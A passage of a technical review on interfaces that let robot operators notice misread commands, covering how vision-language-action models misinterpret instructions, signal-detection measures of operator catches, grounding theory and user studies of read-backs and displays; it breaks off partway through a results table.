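# Explanation interfaces that help operators notice when a robot has misread a command

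## How robots take commands, how they misread them, and how catching a misreading is measured

A robot that takes commands in ordinary language has to turn sentences into movement, and it sometimes misreads them. A misreading happens when the robot settles on an action, object, place or condition other than the one the operator meant. The operator is the person who gives the command or supervises the robot, and who can stop or correct it. Explanation interfaces show the operator what the robot has taken the command to mean. They can outline the chosen object on a screen, ask a question, animate the coming movement, or put a plan or a reason into words. Experiments are needed to find out whether these interfaces help operators notice a misreading in time. The answer depends partly on how the robot gets from words to motion, because that determines what the interface can show.

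### From words to motion

In a staged system, separate programs handle a command such as "put the red cup on the shelf" in turn. A speech recogniser transcribes the words. A language component works out the action and the referents, which are the things the words refer to (here, a particular cup and shelf). A planner breaks the job into steps (reach, grasp, lift, carry, release), and a motion program computes a path for the arm that avoids hitting anything. Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019) built a pipeline of this kind in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog*, and used its clarifying questions to improve both the parsing of sentences and the link between words such as "red" and the properties of objects.

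*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system, built from off-the-shelf parts around an industrial arm. A commercial speech service transcribes the operator, and the system processes a command only if it ends with the word "execute". One vision model divides the camera image into objects and another labels them. In one version of the system, a language model then writes the steps directly. In the other, it translates the request into a formal goal, and a conventional solver searches for a sequence of actions that reaches it. The operator sees the plan before the arm moves and can change it. In one demonstration, the user asked for a different order of actions and the system rebuilt the sequence.

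The programs in such a system pass each other information that a person can read. For the red cup, this would include a transcript, an entry for the cup, a goal, a list of steps and a path. The entry can be simple. *EarlyCommit* (2026), a module for robots that take spoken requests, uses a list that gives each object an identifier, a colour, a shape and a position such as "middle front". A designer who wants to show the operator what the robot understood can start by displaying the information the programs already exchange.

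Errors in one stage pass to the next. In the recordings of *SigmaCollab* (2025), a dataset of people getting live help with physical tasks, the speech recogniser had an average word error rate of 20.2%. This was the smallest English version of Whisper, and a larger one would probably make fewer errors, but a single wrong word can send a robot arm to the wrong object. Later stages may not correct the mistake. The solver that Sangchai and colleagues used blocks an impossible goal because it finds no plan, but it cannot block a goal that is possible but wrong. If the robot misreads a command as "put the blue cup on the shelf", the solver can still find a plan for it.

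### One network in place of the stages

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces this design to Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023. Earlier that year, Google's PaLM-E model took in a scene and wrote commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left", which a second, smaller model turned into movement. For RT-2, the team removed the smaller model and trained the large one to control the arm directly. RT-2 received a prompt and a camera image and returned a string of numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opened. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task.

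A plain vision-language-action model (VLA) has no step between reading "put the red cup on the shelf" and outputting the numbers that move the arm at which it writes down which cup it has chosen. Some VLAs do write out their reasoning before they act, but the arm may not follow it. Even without written reasoning, the choice may be detectable in the network's internal state. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 simulated runs in which π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, had executed the wrong one of ten known tasks. For each run, it computed the internal state that each task's own instruction would have produced in the same scene, then ranked the ten tasks by how close those states were to the actual one. The task the arm executed ranked first in 34 of the 45 runs, compared with 22 when the tasks were ranked by wording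 alone. A display might therefore, in principle, use the network's internal state to show which task the robot is about to perform, though a kitchen offers more than ten possible tasks.

Other designers put a language layer back on top. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a general vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text) to supervise a VLA, keep a written plan and reword the instruction when the arm stalled. In one episode, the command was to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on the cutting board. The supervising model correctly chose the peeler and issued the instruction "Place the green-handled peeler on the cutting board", but the VLA delivered a knife. An operator reading the supervisor's plan on a screen would have seen the right tool named while the arm carried the wrong one.

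### Where misreadings arise

| What goes wrong | What happens to "put the red cup on the shelf" |
|---|---|
| Wrong word | The recogniser writes "cap" for "cup", and the arm fetches a red cap |
| Wrong object | The arm takes the orange mug next to the cup |
| Wrong action | The arm pushes the cup along the table towards the shelf |
| Wrong place | The cup goes on the lower shelf; the operator meant the upper one |
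| Dropped condition | The operator added "once it's dry", and the arm puts it up wet |
| Unstated assumption | The operator took it for granted that the cup would stand upright, and it ends up on its side |

Some of these have close counterparts in the test runs that Shen and colleagues examined. Besides the knife case, one robot turned the front-left knob of a stove when the command named the rear-left burner. Another had to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and then stir, but began stirring with one piece still on the counter. That error could count as either a dropped condition or a lost step, and the rows generally have no sharp boundaries.

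Ordinary commands often rely on unstated assumptions. *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (2022) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to "grasp the cube" without specifying which one, so the robot may pick up the red one by chance. A clearly worded command can also be a problem in some scenes, as when a robot is told to "pick up the toy car" but the car is outside its view, an example from *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). Because a misreading is defined by what the operator meant, it includes the operator's own slips, which the 2022 paper also counts as a cause of misunderstanding. If someone says "blue" while thinking of the red cup, a robot that works perfectly will pick up the blue one. An outline around the blue cup gives that person the same chance to notice the mistake as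 if the robot had made it.

*Guardian* (2025), a system for detecting failures in robot manipulation, separates planning errors from execution errors and lists "wrong object" under both. The plan can name the wrong cup, or the arm can pick up the wrong cup even though the plan names the right one. An operator who reads the plan can catch only the planning error.

### Why the robot usually gives no sign

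A robot can detect a failed grasp immediately, because its fingers close on nothing or its camera still shows the cup on the table, and it can then try again. A misread command leaves no such evidence. The robot picks up an object and delivers it, and every check that compares the movement with the robot's own goal passes, even though that goal is wrong.

Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) make the same contrast in *I-FailSense* between control errors, which often show in the images alone, and "semantic misalignment", which shows only when one compares the images with the instruction. To train a detector for misalignment, they took recordings of successful runs and paired half of them with an instruction for a different task of the same type, such as "lift the blue block" for a run in which the arm lifts the red one. The detector judged 90% of simulated runs correctly but only 74% of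 real ones, which is still useful as a second check. The monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) has one part that detects erratic behaviour by measuring how much the distribution of the robot's actions shifts over time. That part would presumably miss a confident misreading, and the monitor needs a separate vision-language model to judge whether steady, consistent action is solving the task.

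Chen and colleagues measured how steady a robot's wrong behaviour looks. When they changed a familiar command so that it asked for a plate on the cabinet instead of a bowl, π0.5 could move the bowl anyway, with a clean grasp and a path much like the ones in its training data. They ran 381 such probes, changing the command or the scene, and people labelled the results. In 69% the arm followed a behaviour it knew from training: the original task, another trained task or a mixture. In 27% it did more or less what the changed situation required, and in only 4% was its motion incoherent. The team designed the changes to provoke errors, so 69% is a poor guide to how often a robot in daily use goes wrong. But when the arm did go wrong, it usually carried out a familiar behaviour, so an onlooker watching for jerks and hesitation would see few signs of the error.

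Dialogue researchers distinguish misunderstanding from non-understanding, in which a system arrives at no interpretation and can ask the speaker to repeat. Current VLAs seem to have almost no equivalent of non-understanding. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six VLAs an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving in all 200 runs, and five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. Two of the models also received impossible commands, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", and completed an unrequested task in 61% and 73% of runs. Extra training to hold still on empty or meaningless input stopped the unrequested tasks on that input, but the arm still started moving every time an instruction named an absent object. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) found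 a compatible pattern in the internals of two VLAs, which reacted strongly to directional words but little when the instruction named an absent object.

These models do respond to language. When Jang and colleagues gave the same two models the command for a different, feasible task in the scene, the models completed it in 92% and 96% of runs. The command influences which feasible task the robot performs, but not whether it acts at all, so when it should ask a question, it smoothly performs a different task instead.

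### How much misreading there is in 2026

Small changes in wording can determine whether a robot carries out a command. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time for "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time for "switch on the hot plate", with 50 arrangements of the scene for each phrase. "Fire up the stove" also worked every time, while "turn on the stove" worked in 6% of runs. In another task, writing "pepsi" in lowercase raised the success rate by 44 percentage points. An operator could not guess from the wording which commands are likely to fail. The study counted successes, so its figures do not show what the arm did in the other 98% of hot-plate runs. It may have moved directly to another object or fumbled.

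Their remedy is to have a language model rewrite each command once, using rules learned from past runs, before the VLA receives it. The best set of rules raised the success rate on twelve new tasks by 16 to 27% in relative terms. The starting point was low, since the robot succeeded in 23% of runs without rewriting when ordinary people phrased the commands. Rewriting adds a step where a command's meaning can change, but it also produces a sentence that an interface could show the operator.

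If the problem is this large, one might wonder how the same models score above 90% on standard tests. Part of the answer is that the tests barely need language. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never saw any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 household tasks, against 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, put a number on this weakness of test scenes. Their "scene entropy" is the uncertainty about the task, in bits, that remains once one has seen the scene:

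H(T | S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here p(s) is the share of training examples that use scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of examples in scene s that belong to task t. If each scene goes with only one task, the entropy is zero and a robot can succeed while ignoring the command. A scene with sixteen equally common tasks has an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The four suites of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that many VLA studies use, average 0.88 bits. Guo and colleagues built scenes that average 3.78 bits.

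They then trained nine models on these scenes and scored intent (whether the robot went for the right object, place or branch of the command) separately from execution. With familiar commands in familiar layouts, π0.5 scored 99.1% on intent for commands like "pick up the block to the right of the red ball". When the experimenters moved the reference objects but kept the wording, it scored 45.5%, and its predecessor π0 fell from 98.2% to zero. π0.5's execution score in the changed layout was 43.8%, so the arm nearly always completed the task when the model had chosen correctly. No model averaged above 55.7% on intent across all the tests. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with commands from its training and 6 of 40 with new commands about the same objects, though the new commands were not matched to the old ones for difficulty. Guo and colleagues leave open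 whether more varied training would close the gap.

They also built a robot controller on a stronger vision-language model, which on its own answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly. The controller still failed badly on new layouts and wordings. A correct answer to "which one is the red cube?" therefore gives an operator weak evidence about which cube the arm will take.

Shen and colleagues audited 193 failed runs of a VLA from Xiaomi on simulated household tasks. They estimate that 24% of the failures came from choosing the wrong target, 19% from losing track of order or progress, and 53% from physical errors. In a separate 200-scene test, the same VLA failed in 42.5% of runs. Assuming the same breakdown of failures, about one run in ten in that test would have failed because the VLA chose the wrong target.

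### What an interface can show, and when

The simplest thing an interface can show is the action the robot intends to take. An interpretation display is a picture of what the robot heard, what it sees and how it understood the command, shown on a screen, in a headset or projected onto the table. In a read-back, the robot restates the command as it understood it and waits for a yes or no. A motion preview draws the planned movement. All three assume that the robot has settled on one interpretation, which it may not have done. In *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots*, Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward (2020) advise developers to have robots keep several hypotheses about the user's goal, with probabilities, and acknowledge that simple representations a person can inspect may then no longer be adequate.

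Confidence is therefore a second option for display. Stated confidence helps only if it has good calibration, meaning that it matches how often the robot is right. *EarlyCommit* calibrates the model's raw probabilities p by rescaling them with a single fitted number T, as softmax(log p / T), so that the robot is right about nine times in ten when its confidence is 0.9. After each word, the robot grasps its best candidate if that candidate passes a threshold, and otherwise waits. If the sentence ends with no candidate above the threshold, it asks. The remaining option is to display reasons, such as "I chose this one because you said red". Their usefulness is limited by their faithfulness, which is how well they match what actually determines the action.

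When an explanation appears matters as much as what it contains. A display before the movement can prevent the error, but it adds a pause to every command, including the many that the robot got right. A display during the movement adds no pause, but the operator has to be watching and has to catch the error before the arm reaches the cup. An explanation afterwards can help with the next command and perhaps with putting the cup back, but it comes too late to stop a burner from being turned on. Designs built for speed leave less time for a display before the movement. With one red object on the table, a robot of the *EarlyCommit* type may start to reach before the speaker gets to "cup".

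### Counting what operators catch

Testing whether an interface works requires some trials in which the robot misreads the command and some in which it reads the command correctly. In each trial, the operator either stops the robot or lets it continue. The hit rate is the share of misreadings in which the operator stops the robot, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct readings in which the operator stops it. A study that reports only the hit rate can be badly misleading, because an operator who stops the robot every time has a hit rate of 100%.

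Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (say "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, higher proportions give positive values and lower ones give negative values. An operator who catches 70% of misreadings and wrongly stops 10% of correct actions has a d′ of 0.524 − (−1.282), or about 1.81. A colleague who catches 95% but wrongly stops 44% of correct actions also has a d′ of about 1.8. This colleague is more willing to say "stop" but no better at telling a misreading from a correct reading. An operator who guesses has a d′ of zero, no matter how often they say "stop".

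An operator with a respectable d′ can still make many unnecessary stops if the robot rarely errs. If the robot misreads 10 of 100 commands, the operator with rates of 0.7 and 0.1 catches 7 of the misreadings but also stops 9 of the 90 correct readings, so 7 of the 16 stops are justified. If the robot misreads only 1 command in 100, 1,000 commands lead to 7 justified stops and 99 unjustified ones, so about 7% are justified. The rough estimate for the Xiaomi model is near 1 in 10, but a robot that people would tolerate in their kitchens should be closer to 1 in 100. Experiments often use much higher error rates. If half of all trials contain a misreading, 7 in 8 stops are justified, and participants who have learned to expect errors may stay more alert than someone whose robot has been right all week.

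Many studies of robot explanations instead measure whether people foresee a collision, whether they can work out why a task failed, or how much they trust the robot. These results can hint at what would help operators catch misreadings, but trust in particular can rise while d′ stays the same.

Reading displays and answering questions also takes effort, which researchers usually measure with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, along with their effort, frustration and performance. The ratings combine into a workload score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more demanding tasks.

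## What an explanation must reveal for a misreading to be caught

An interface can raise an operator's d′ only if it shows something different when the robot has misread the command. The reply "OK" doesn't help, because the robot can give it whether or not it has understood. People face the same problem when talking to each other, and research on conversation describes how they deal with it.

### Evidence of being understood

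In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" for the process by which two people establish that one has understood the other. Speakers look for positive evidence of understanding, not just a lack of objections, and how much they want depends on what is at stake. This may be continued attention, an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", or a fitting next turn, such as an answer to the question. When details matter, listeners often restate what they heard. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time.

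These kinds of evidence differ in what they can expose. Clark and Brennan borrow a joke in which Groucho Marx says "I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico's question exposes the misunderstanding at once, and an "OK" would have hidden it. From a robot, "OK" shows at most that it registered some speech. The robot gives the same answer whether it has settled on the right cup or the wrong one, so an operator who relies on that answer can't tell the two cases apart (d′ = 0).

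Suppose the operator says "put the cup on the shelf", meaning the red cup and the upper shelf, but the robot selects the blue cup and the lower shelf.

| What the robot gives back | What the operator can catch |
|---|---|
| "OK" | Neither error |
| "Put the cup on the shelf?" | Neither error, though it would expose a misheard word |
| "Put the blue cup on the shelf?" | The wrong cup |
| An outline around the blue cup and a mark on the lower shelf | Both errors |
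| The movement itself | Both errors, but the wrong shelf only once the arm is carrying the cup |

Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, applied the theory to commands that people give to machines. In her example, a man copies two files into a directory called "public" that he has forgotten to create. The computer writes the first file under the name "public" and then overwrites it with the second. Both commands are legal, so no error message appears, and only the user can tell that anything is wrong. A later version of the operating system asked whether to overwrite the file "public". The word "overwrite" is one clue to the mistake, and the word "file" is another, because the user expected a directory.

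Brennan divides how a machine handles a command into eight states, including recognising the input as well formed, interpreting it, matching it to something the machine can do, and acting. For risky commands, she recommends that the machine give positive evidence just before the step that carries the risk. For a robot arm, that would be after it chooses a cup and before it moves. A transcript on a screen covers only the words, so it comes too early to expose a wrong choice of cup. Brennan also warns that confirming every command is tiresome and that people may start to answer "yes" automatically.

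*Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, 2023) makes a related distinction between explanations that show what a robot has understood and justifications of its decisions. A robot's justification can make sense even when the robot is doing the wrong task.

### The verification argument

Grounding theory describes what evidence could expose a misreading, but an operator may still ignore it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a more general argument about people who decide whether to accept a machine's answer. Together with later work on effort, it runs roughly as follows:

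1. To catch an error, a person has to judge whether this particular answer is right. Knowing how the machine usually reasons does not settle that.
2. To judge the answer, the person has to compare it with something they already know.
3. People tend to make the comparison only if it takes less effort than the alternatives, which are working out the answer themselves or letting the machine go ahead and watching what happens.
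4. An explanation therefore helps people catch errors to the extent that it makes the comparison possible and cheap.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier experiments, on tasks such as predicting reoffending, spotting fake reviews and answering trivia questions. Each comparison shows whether a person and a machine together did better than either alone. They did in all five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the answer. Of the other 24, they did better in only three, and in those they did just as well without the explanation. This split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already published, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as a test of it.

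*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides experimental evidence on effort from five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its path drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The team measured how often people accepted a wrong suggestion (100% minus the hit rate).

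On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference. On the largest, 50 squares by 50, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers, presumably because tracing a line is much easier than solving a maze of that size. A written list of the same steps ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. When the drawing changed colour after the path crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

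The drawn path and the written list contained the same information, but only the drawing helped. For a robot, the drawing might correspond to an outline around the cup in the camera image, and the list to an entry such as "object 3, middle front".

Operators know which cup they meant, which gives them a large advantage over the people in most of these experiments. Someone reading a defendant's file does not know whether that person will reoffend, and someone facing a maze has to trace the path. An operator can tell at a glance whether an outlined cup is the one they meant, so misread commands are one of the more favourable cases for explanation. However, knowing which cup they meant does not help the operator judge whether the arm will hit the lamp on its way there.

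The argument also needs an extra condition when applied to robots instead of mazes, because approving a read-back protects the operator only if the robot's movement follows it. Fok and Weld hold that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation describes how the machine really reached its answer, as long as a person can check that answer. But a read-back describes a movement that has not happened yet. A robot can state a plausible plan and then act against it, as *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out, and as happened with the peeler and the knife.

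### Commands that are hard to check

With some commands, the operator has little to compare the robot's reading with. Someone who says "put the cup somewhere safe" may have no place in mind. If the robot proposes the top shelf, the operator has to decide whether that will do, which takes more thought than recognising a mistake. The proposal may also sway them. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people were influenced by advice they received before forming their own view. Unless the operator would have ruled out the top shelf, the robot has not misread the command, and the exchange is more like joint planning than checking.

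A picture of the planned result can expose an assumption that neither the operator nor the robot stated. Suppose the operator assumes a cup will stand upright, but the robot plans to lay it on its side. The explanation "I'll put the red cup on the upper shelf" gives the operator no reason to object, because it leaves out the cup's orientation. A picture has to show the cup in some position, so the operator would see it lying on its side and object immediately.

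In other commands, the operator knows the criterion but not which object meets it. If the command is "bring me the oldest carton of milk", an outline around one carton shows which one the robot chose, but not whether it is the oldest. Fok and Weld describe a similar maze puzzle, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. They predict that drawing the route to the suggested exit would not help people, but drawing the shortest route to every exit would. The milk display would likewise have to show the date on every carton.

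A restatement can also fail because it repeats the operator's words. With two cups on the table, "Put the cup on the shelf?" fits both, so the operator will say yes even if the robot has picked the wrong one. Clark and Brennan describe how people repeat words exactly to confirm a number or a spelling, but offer a new description or point to confirm which person or object someone means. In one of Brennan's examples, a woman hears the question "You don't have any nails, do you?" and replies "Fingernails?", and learns that the speaker wanted to put up pictures. If she had repeated "nails", both would have carried on with different nails in mind.

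Repeating the operator's words may even make a misreading harder to notice. Brennan notes that people use the same expression to mark their belief that they are talking about the same thing, so an operator who hears the robot repeat "the cup" could assume it means the same cup, when the repetition confirms only the word. A useful restatement has to include a detail that would change if the robot had chosen a different cup, as in "the blue cup by the sink".

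### Explanations that correct the person

A well-developed theory of robot explanation assumes that the person is mistaken, not the robot. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues consider a robot whose plan looks odd because the person has a different model of the task. A model consists of the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. In their example, a Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives anywhere. A person who does not know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and wonders about the extra step. The explanation corrects the person's model by stating that driving requires a tucked arm.

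Formally, the robot has a plan π that is the cheapest in its own model. It looks for changes to the person's model that produce an updated model M′ in which

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

The search looks for changes to the person's model that make the cost of the robot's plan equal to that of the lowest-cost plan possible in the updated model. The person then has no better plan to compare with the robot's. The search gives priority to the shortest list of changes that achieves this, and every change moves the person's model towards the robot's.

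This works well when the robot has the goal right. It can fail when the robot has misread the command, because the method needs a copy of the person's model, which the 2017 paper assumes is available. A robot that takes "the cup" to mean the blue one will normally also record the blue cup as what the person wants, so it finds no difference between the two goals and has nothing to explain about them. If it did find the difference, the method would present the blue cup as a correction for the person to accept. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could negotiate in later dialogue and change the robot's model, but they leave that aside. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the same one-way definition of an explanation.

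*Goal Alignment* (2023) deals with people who set the wrong goal because they have false beliefs about the robot. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that in some cases nothing such a person would think to specify leads to the behaviour they expect, for instance when two switches do the reverse of what the person believes. A read-back would not help there, because the person would confirm the wrong switch, but a picture of the expected result might.

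Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues later tested model reconciliation in a mock search-and-rescue task, where the robot's map was up to date and the person's was not. First, 22 people played the robot and explained plans by marking changes on a teammate's map. Most of those with no limit marked every difference, while most of those who had to be brief marked only the fewest differences needed to explain the plan. In a second study, 27 people judged whether a robot's plans were the best available, and could give up a few points for an explanation. Those who asked for one usually judged correctly. When the plan was not the best one on their own map, the theory predicted that participants would want an explanation, but about 40% of the time they did not ask for one.

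The study could not measure how often people catch misreadings, because only the maps differed and none of the plans was wrong. The 40% figure is still a reason for caution about showing explanations only on request, since an operator who suspects nothing has even less reason to ask for one.

Reasons can also be persuasive. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes had 26 people fill in a colour version of Sudoku with a robot that knew the solutions. When a player was about to make a fatal move, the robot warned them, with or without giving a reason. Eight of ten games ended in failure when it gave no reason, compared with two of ten when it gave one. The robot was always correct, so players were right to follow its reasons. An operator whose robot has misread a command needs to reject its reasons, and the experiment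 did not test whether good-sounding reasons would make that harder.

### When checking pays

Even a display that exposes misreadings well can waste time if there are few to expose. In an invented example, each check takes 3 seconds and catches 80% of misreadings. A misreading that slips through costs 120 seconds. The operator also wrongly rejects 2% of correct readings, and each of these takes 10 seconds to sort out. If the robot misreads a share p of commands, checking saves an average of 0.8 × 120 × p = 96p seconds per command and costs 3 + 0.2(1 − p) seconds. The two are equal when

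96p = 3 + 0.2(1 − p), which gives p = 3.2 / 96.2 ≈ 0.033

Checking therefore saves time only when the robot misreads more than about 3.3% of commands. If it misreads one in ten, which is close to the rough estimate for the Xiaomi model, the operator loses 1,200 seconds per 100 commands without checks and 558 with them. If it misreads one in a hundred, the operator loses 120 seconds without checks and 344 with them.

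The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If a misreading wastes an hour, checking saves time once more than about 0.1% of commands are misread. If a check takes one second instead of three, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. It rises to 8.8% if the operator would have caught half of the misreadings in time by watching the arm, because the display then adds only 30 percentage points to the hit rate. A robot that could estimate its own chance of error might request a check only when that chance is high, which is the idea behind decision models for when to ask.

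Experiments can measure the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the time a check takes, though many report only some of these. The experimenter usually sets the share of commands that are misread, and how serious a misreading is depends on the job. The 3 seconds also don't account for workload, which some experiments measure while varying the transparency level (how much a system shows of its plan, reasons and expected outcome).

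## Experiments that show people what the robot understood

A display that shows how the robot interpreted a command should expose misreadings that a spoken "OK" hides. Several teams have tested such displays on people giving commands. Most measured how well the task went, which depends only partly on how many misreadings people caught.

### Adding a screen to a spoken read-back

In *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency* (2016), Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak had 20 people command a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, in a furnished room. Each session had 15 commands to pick up, place or clean something. Participants saw pictures of the room before and after each action and worded the commands themselves. The robot combined their speech and pointing with its map of the room, worked out the most likely command and read it back: "You would like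 me to pick up the feather duster, is that correct?" It also pointed an arm at the object it had chosen and turned its head towards where the person had pointed. If the person said no, it asked for the command again.

In the first session, people had only the speech, gaze and pointing. In the other two, they also had either a screen or a virtual-reality headset. Both displays showed a 3D camera image of the room with coloured, numbered objects and surfaces, a cursor for the person's pointing, the words the robot had heard and the command it had inferred. The team provided the display for the first ten commands of a session and removed it for the last five to see whether people had learned anything lasting from it.

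The robot often misidentified the target in an earlier trial with five people and no display. It chose the right target in 89% of utterances when people named the object and did not point, but in between 52% and 65% when the team asked them to point, to avoid naming the object, or both.

The main measure was accuracy, meaning whether the command the person finally confirmed matched the one in the pictures. A wrong command could be recorded only after the robot had read it back and the person had said yes (the experimenter keyed in the answer). Each inaccurate command is therefore an error that went uncorrected at the read-back, whether it began with the robot or with a participant who had misunderstood the picture.

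People using the screen confirmed significantly more correct commands and spent less time on each attempt. The headset did not significantly improve either measure.

Accuracy differs from the hit rate, the share of misreadings people catch, because it also improves when the robot misreads fewer commands. Suppose the robot misreads 40 of 100 commands and people catch 90% of those. Ignoring repeated attempts, 4 misread commands get through and accuracy is 96%. If a display leads people to speak more clearly, so that the robot misreads only 20, accuracy rises to 98% even though people still catch 90% of the misreadings.

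The screen probably helped partly by changing how people gave commands. They used fewer words per command with it, and pointing contributed to about 30% of their commands, up from about 10% without a display. Twelve of the 20 participants adopted the robot's own labels at least once, with commands such as "Pick up object 72". A number is much harder to misread than a description. Perlmutter and colleagues do not report how often people rejected wrong or correct read-backs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better checking. The robot also never carried out the commands. Participants moved the objects themselves after each batch, so carelessly confirming a wrong read-back had no consequences for them.

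Because the session without a display always came first, practice could explain some of the gain. The team chose this order so that nothing people learned from a display could carry over into the baseline, and corrected for practice with a statistical model:

Y = z + μ + β(s − 1) + ε

Y is the logarithm of the measure, z is the person's general ability, μ is the effect of the condition, s is the session number (1, 2 or 3), β is the effect of one session's practice and ε is random variation. Half of the participants had the screen in session 2 and the others in session 3, so comparing them gives an estimate of β. If people were 10% faster when the screen came a session later, the estimated effect of the screen would include only improvement beyond the 10% expected from practice between sessions 1 and 2.

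The correction's weak point is its assumption that practice brings the same percentage gain each time, since people often improve most at the start. *A Comparison of Visualisation Methods for Disambiguating Verbal Requests in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sibirtseva, Karaoguz and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment with three sessions. A request to the robot took 20.6 seconds on average in the first session, 16.8 in the second and 14.4 in the third, a drop of 18% followed by one of 15%. If practice had the same pattern in the PR2 study, the correction would have attributed to the screen a speed-up of about 4% that was due to practice, which is a modest error.

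The gains disappeared when the team took the display away for the last five commands. People had apparently used the display to check or shape each command as they gave it, and had not learned enough about the robot to do without it. They did learn some things, and one participant realised that the robot had heard "dust" as "does" and so had found no verb in the command. But people rated their own understanding of the robot very highly in every condition, even without a display, so an operator's confidence is a poor guide to whether they need a display.

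Eleven of the 20 people liked the screen best, 8 preferred no display and 1 chose the headset. Ten ranked the version without a display last. Those who preferred no display seemed to make less use of the numbers and cursors.

Knowing how a robot works may help people make sense of a display. In *Why robots should be technical* (2020), participants watched videos of three interactions that had gone wrong. Those who had learned about the robot's architecture and also saw a visualisation explained the errors correctly most often. However, the study tested how well people explain errors, and operators first have to notice them.

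### Where to put the display

Sibirtseva and colleagues compared three ways of showing a robot's interpretation of a request: projection onto the table, a monitor beside the table, and a Microsoft HoloLens headset. The 29 participants asked a two-armed YuMi robot for Lego blocks, describing them only by colour and shape. The system highlighted every block that matched the description, and participants could narrow the choice by saying more. Each person used all three displays, in varying order.

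Error rates averaged 1% with projection, 2% with the monitor and 4% with the headset. Each person took 15 turns with each display, so these rates correspond to roughly 4, 9 and 17 errors in 435 turns, and a few errors could change the ranking. The overall difference in error rates only just reached statistical significance. The paper reports the gap between projection and headset as significant but gives p = 1.0 for it, so one of the two must be wrong. The time requests took did not differ significantly between displays.

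The team counted these errors as turns in which a participant described the wrong block, or in which the robot requested a block by highlighting it and the participant picked up a different one. A wrong description can lead to a misreading, but the figures do not show whether people noticed their mistake when the wrong block lit up. Picking up the wrong block is a failure to read the display. The team suspects that the headset's narrow field of view was to blame because it hid part of the table. Newer headsets may do better.

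The experiment also removed the most likely source of robot errors. In a pilot study, an off-the-shelf speech recogniser got many of the block descriptions wrong, so a hidden person did the language understanding in the main experiment. The team left out a condition without a display, partly because each session contained identical blocks that could not be told apart by words alone. The results can therefore help a designer choose between displays, but they cannot show that any display is better than none.

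Projection looks like a good default on a flat table. Twenty-five of the 29 participants preferred it, and they rated it best for observing what the robot was doing. A designer who went by engagement alone would have picked the headset, which scored highest on engagement but had the most errors.

### Letting people ask what the robot sees

The displays in these two experiments appeared automatically. In *Resolving Perception Based Problems in Human-Computer Dialogue*, Schütte (2016) tested information that participants could request, in a series of experiments with his supervisors Kelleher and Mac Namee. Participants typed commands to a simulated robot arm to rearrange boxes and balls to match a target picture. In 14 of the 20 scenes, he planted an error in the robot's vision, so that it missed an object, saw the wrong colour, or mistook a ball for a box or a box for a ball.

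One group worked with no errors, and another had errors but no help. Three more groups had the same errors but could find out what the robot saw. Of these three, the first could press a button for a spoken description of the scene. The second could press a button for markup, which outlined each object the robot had detected and labelled it with the colour and shape assigned to it. The third could type questions such as "Do you see a blue box?"

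| Group | People | Scenes abandoned | Commands with a reference problem | Commands per scene | Seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10 | 5% | 8% | 5.2 | 109 |
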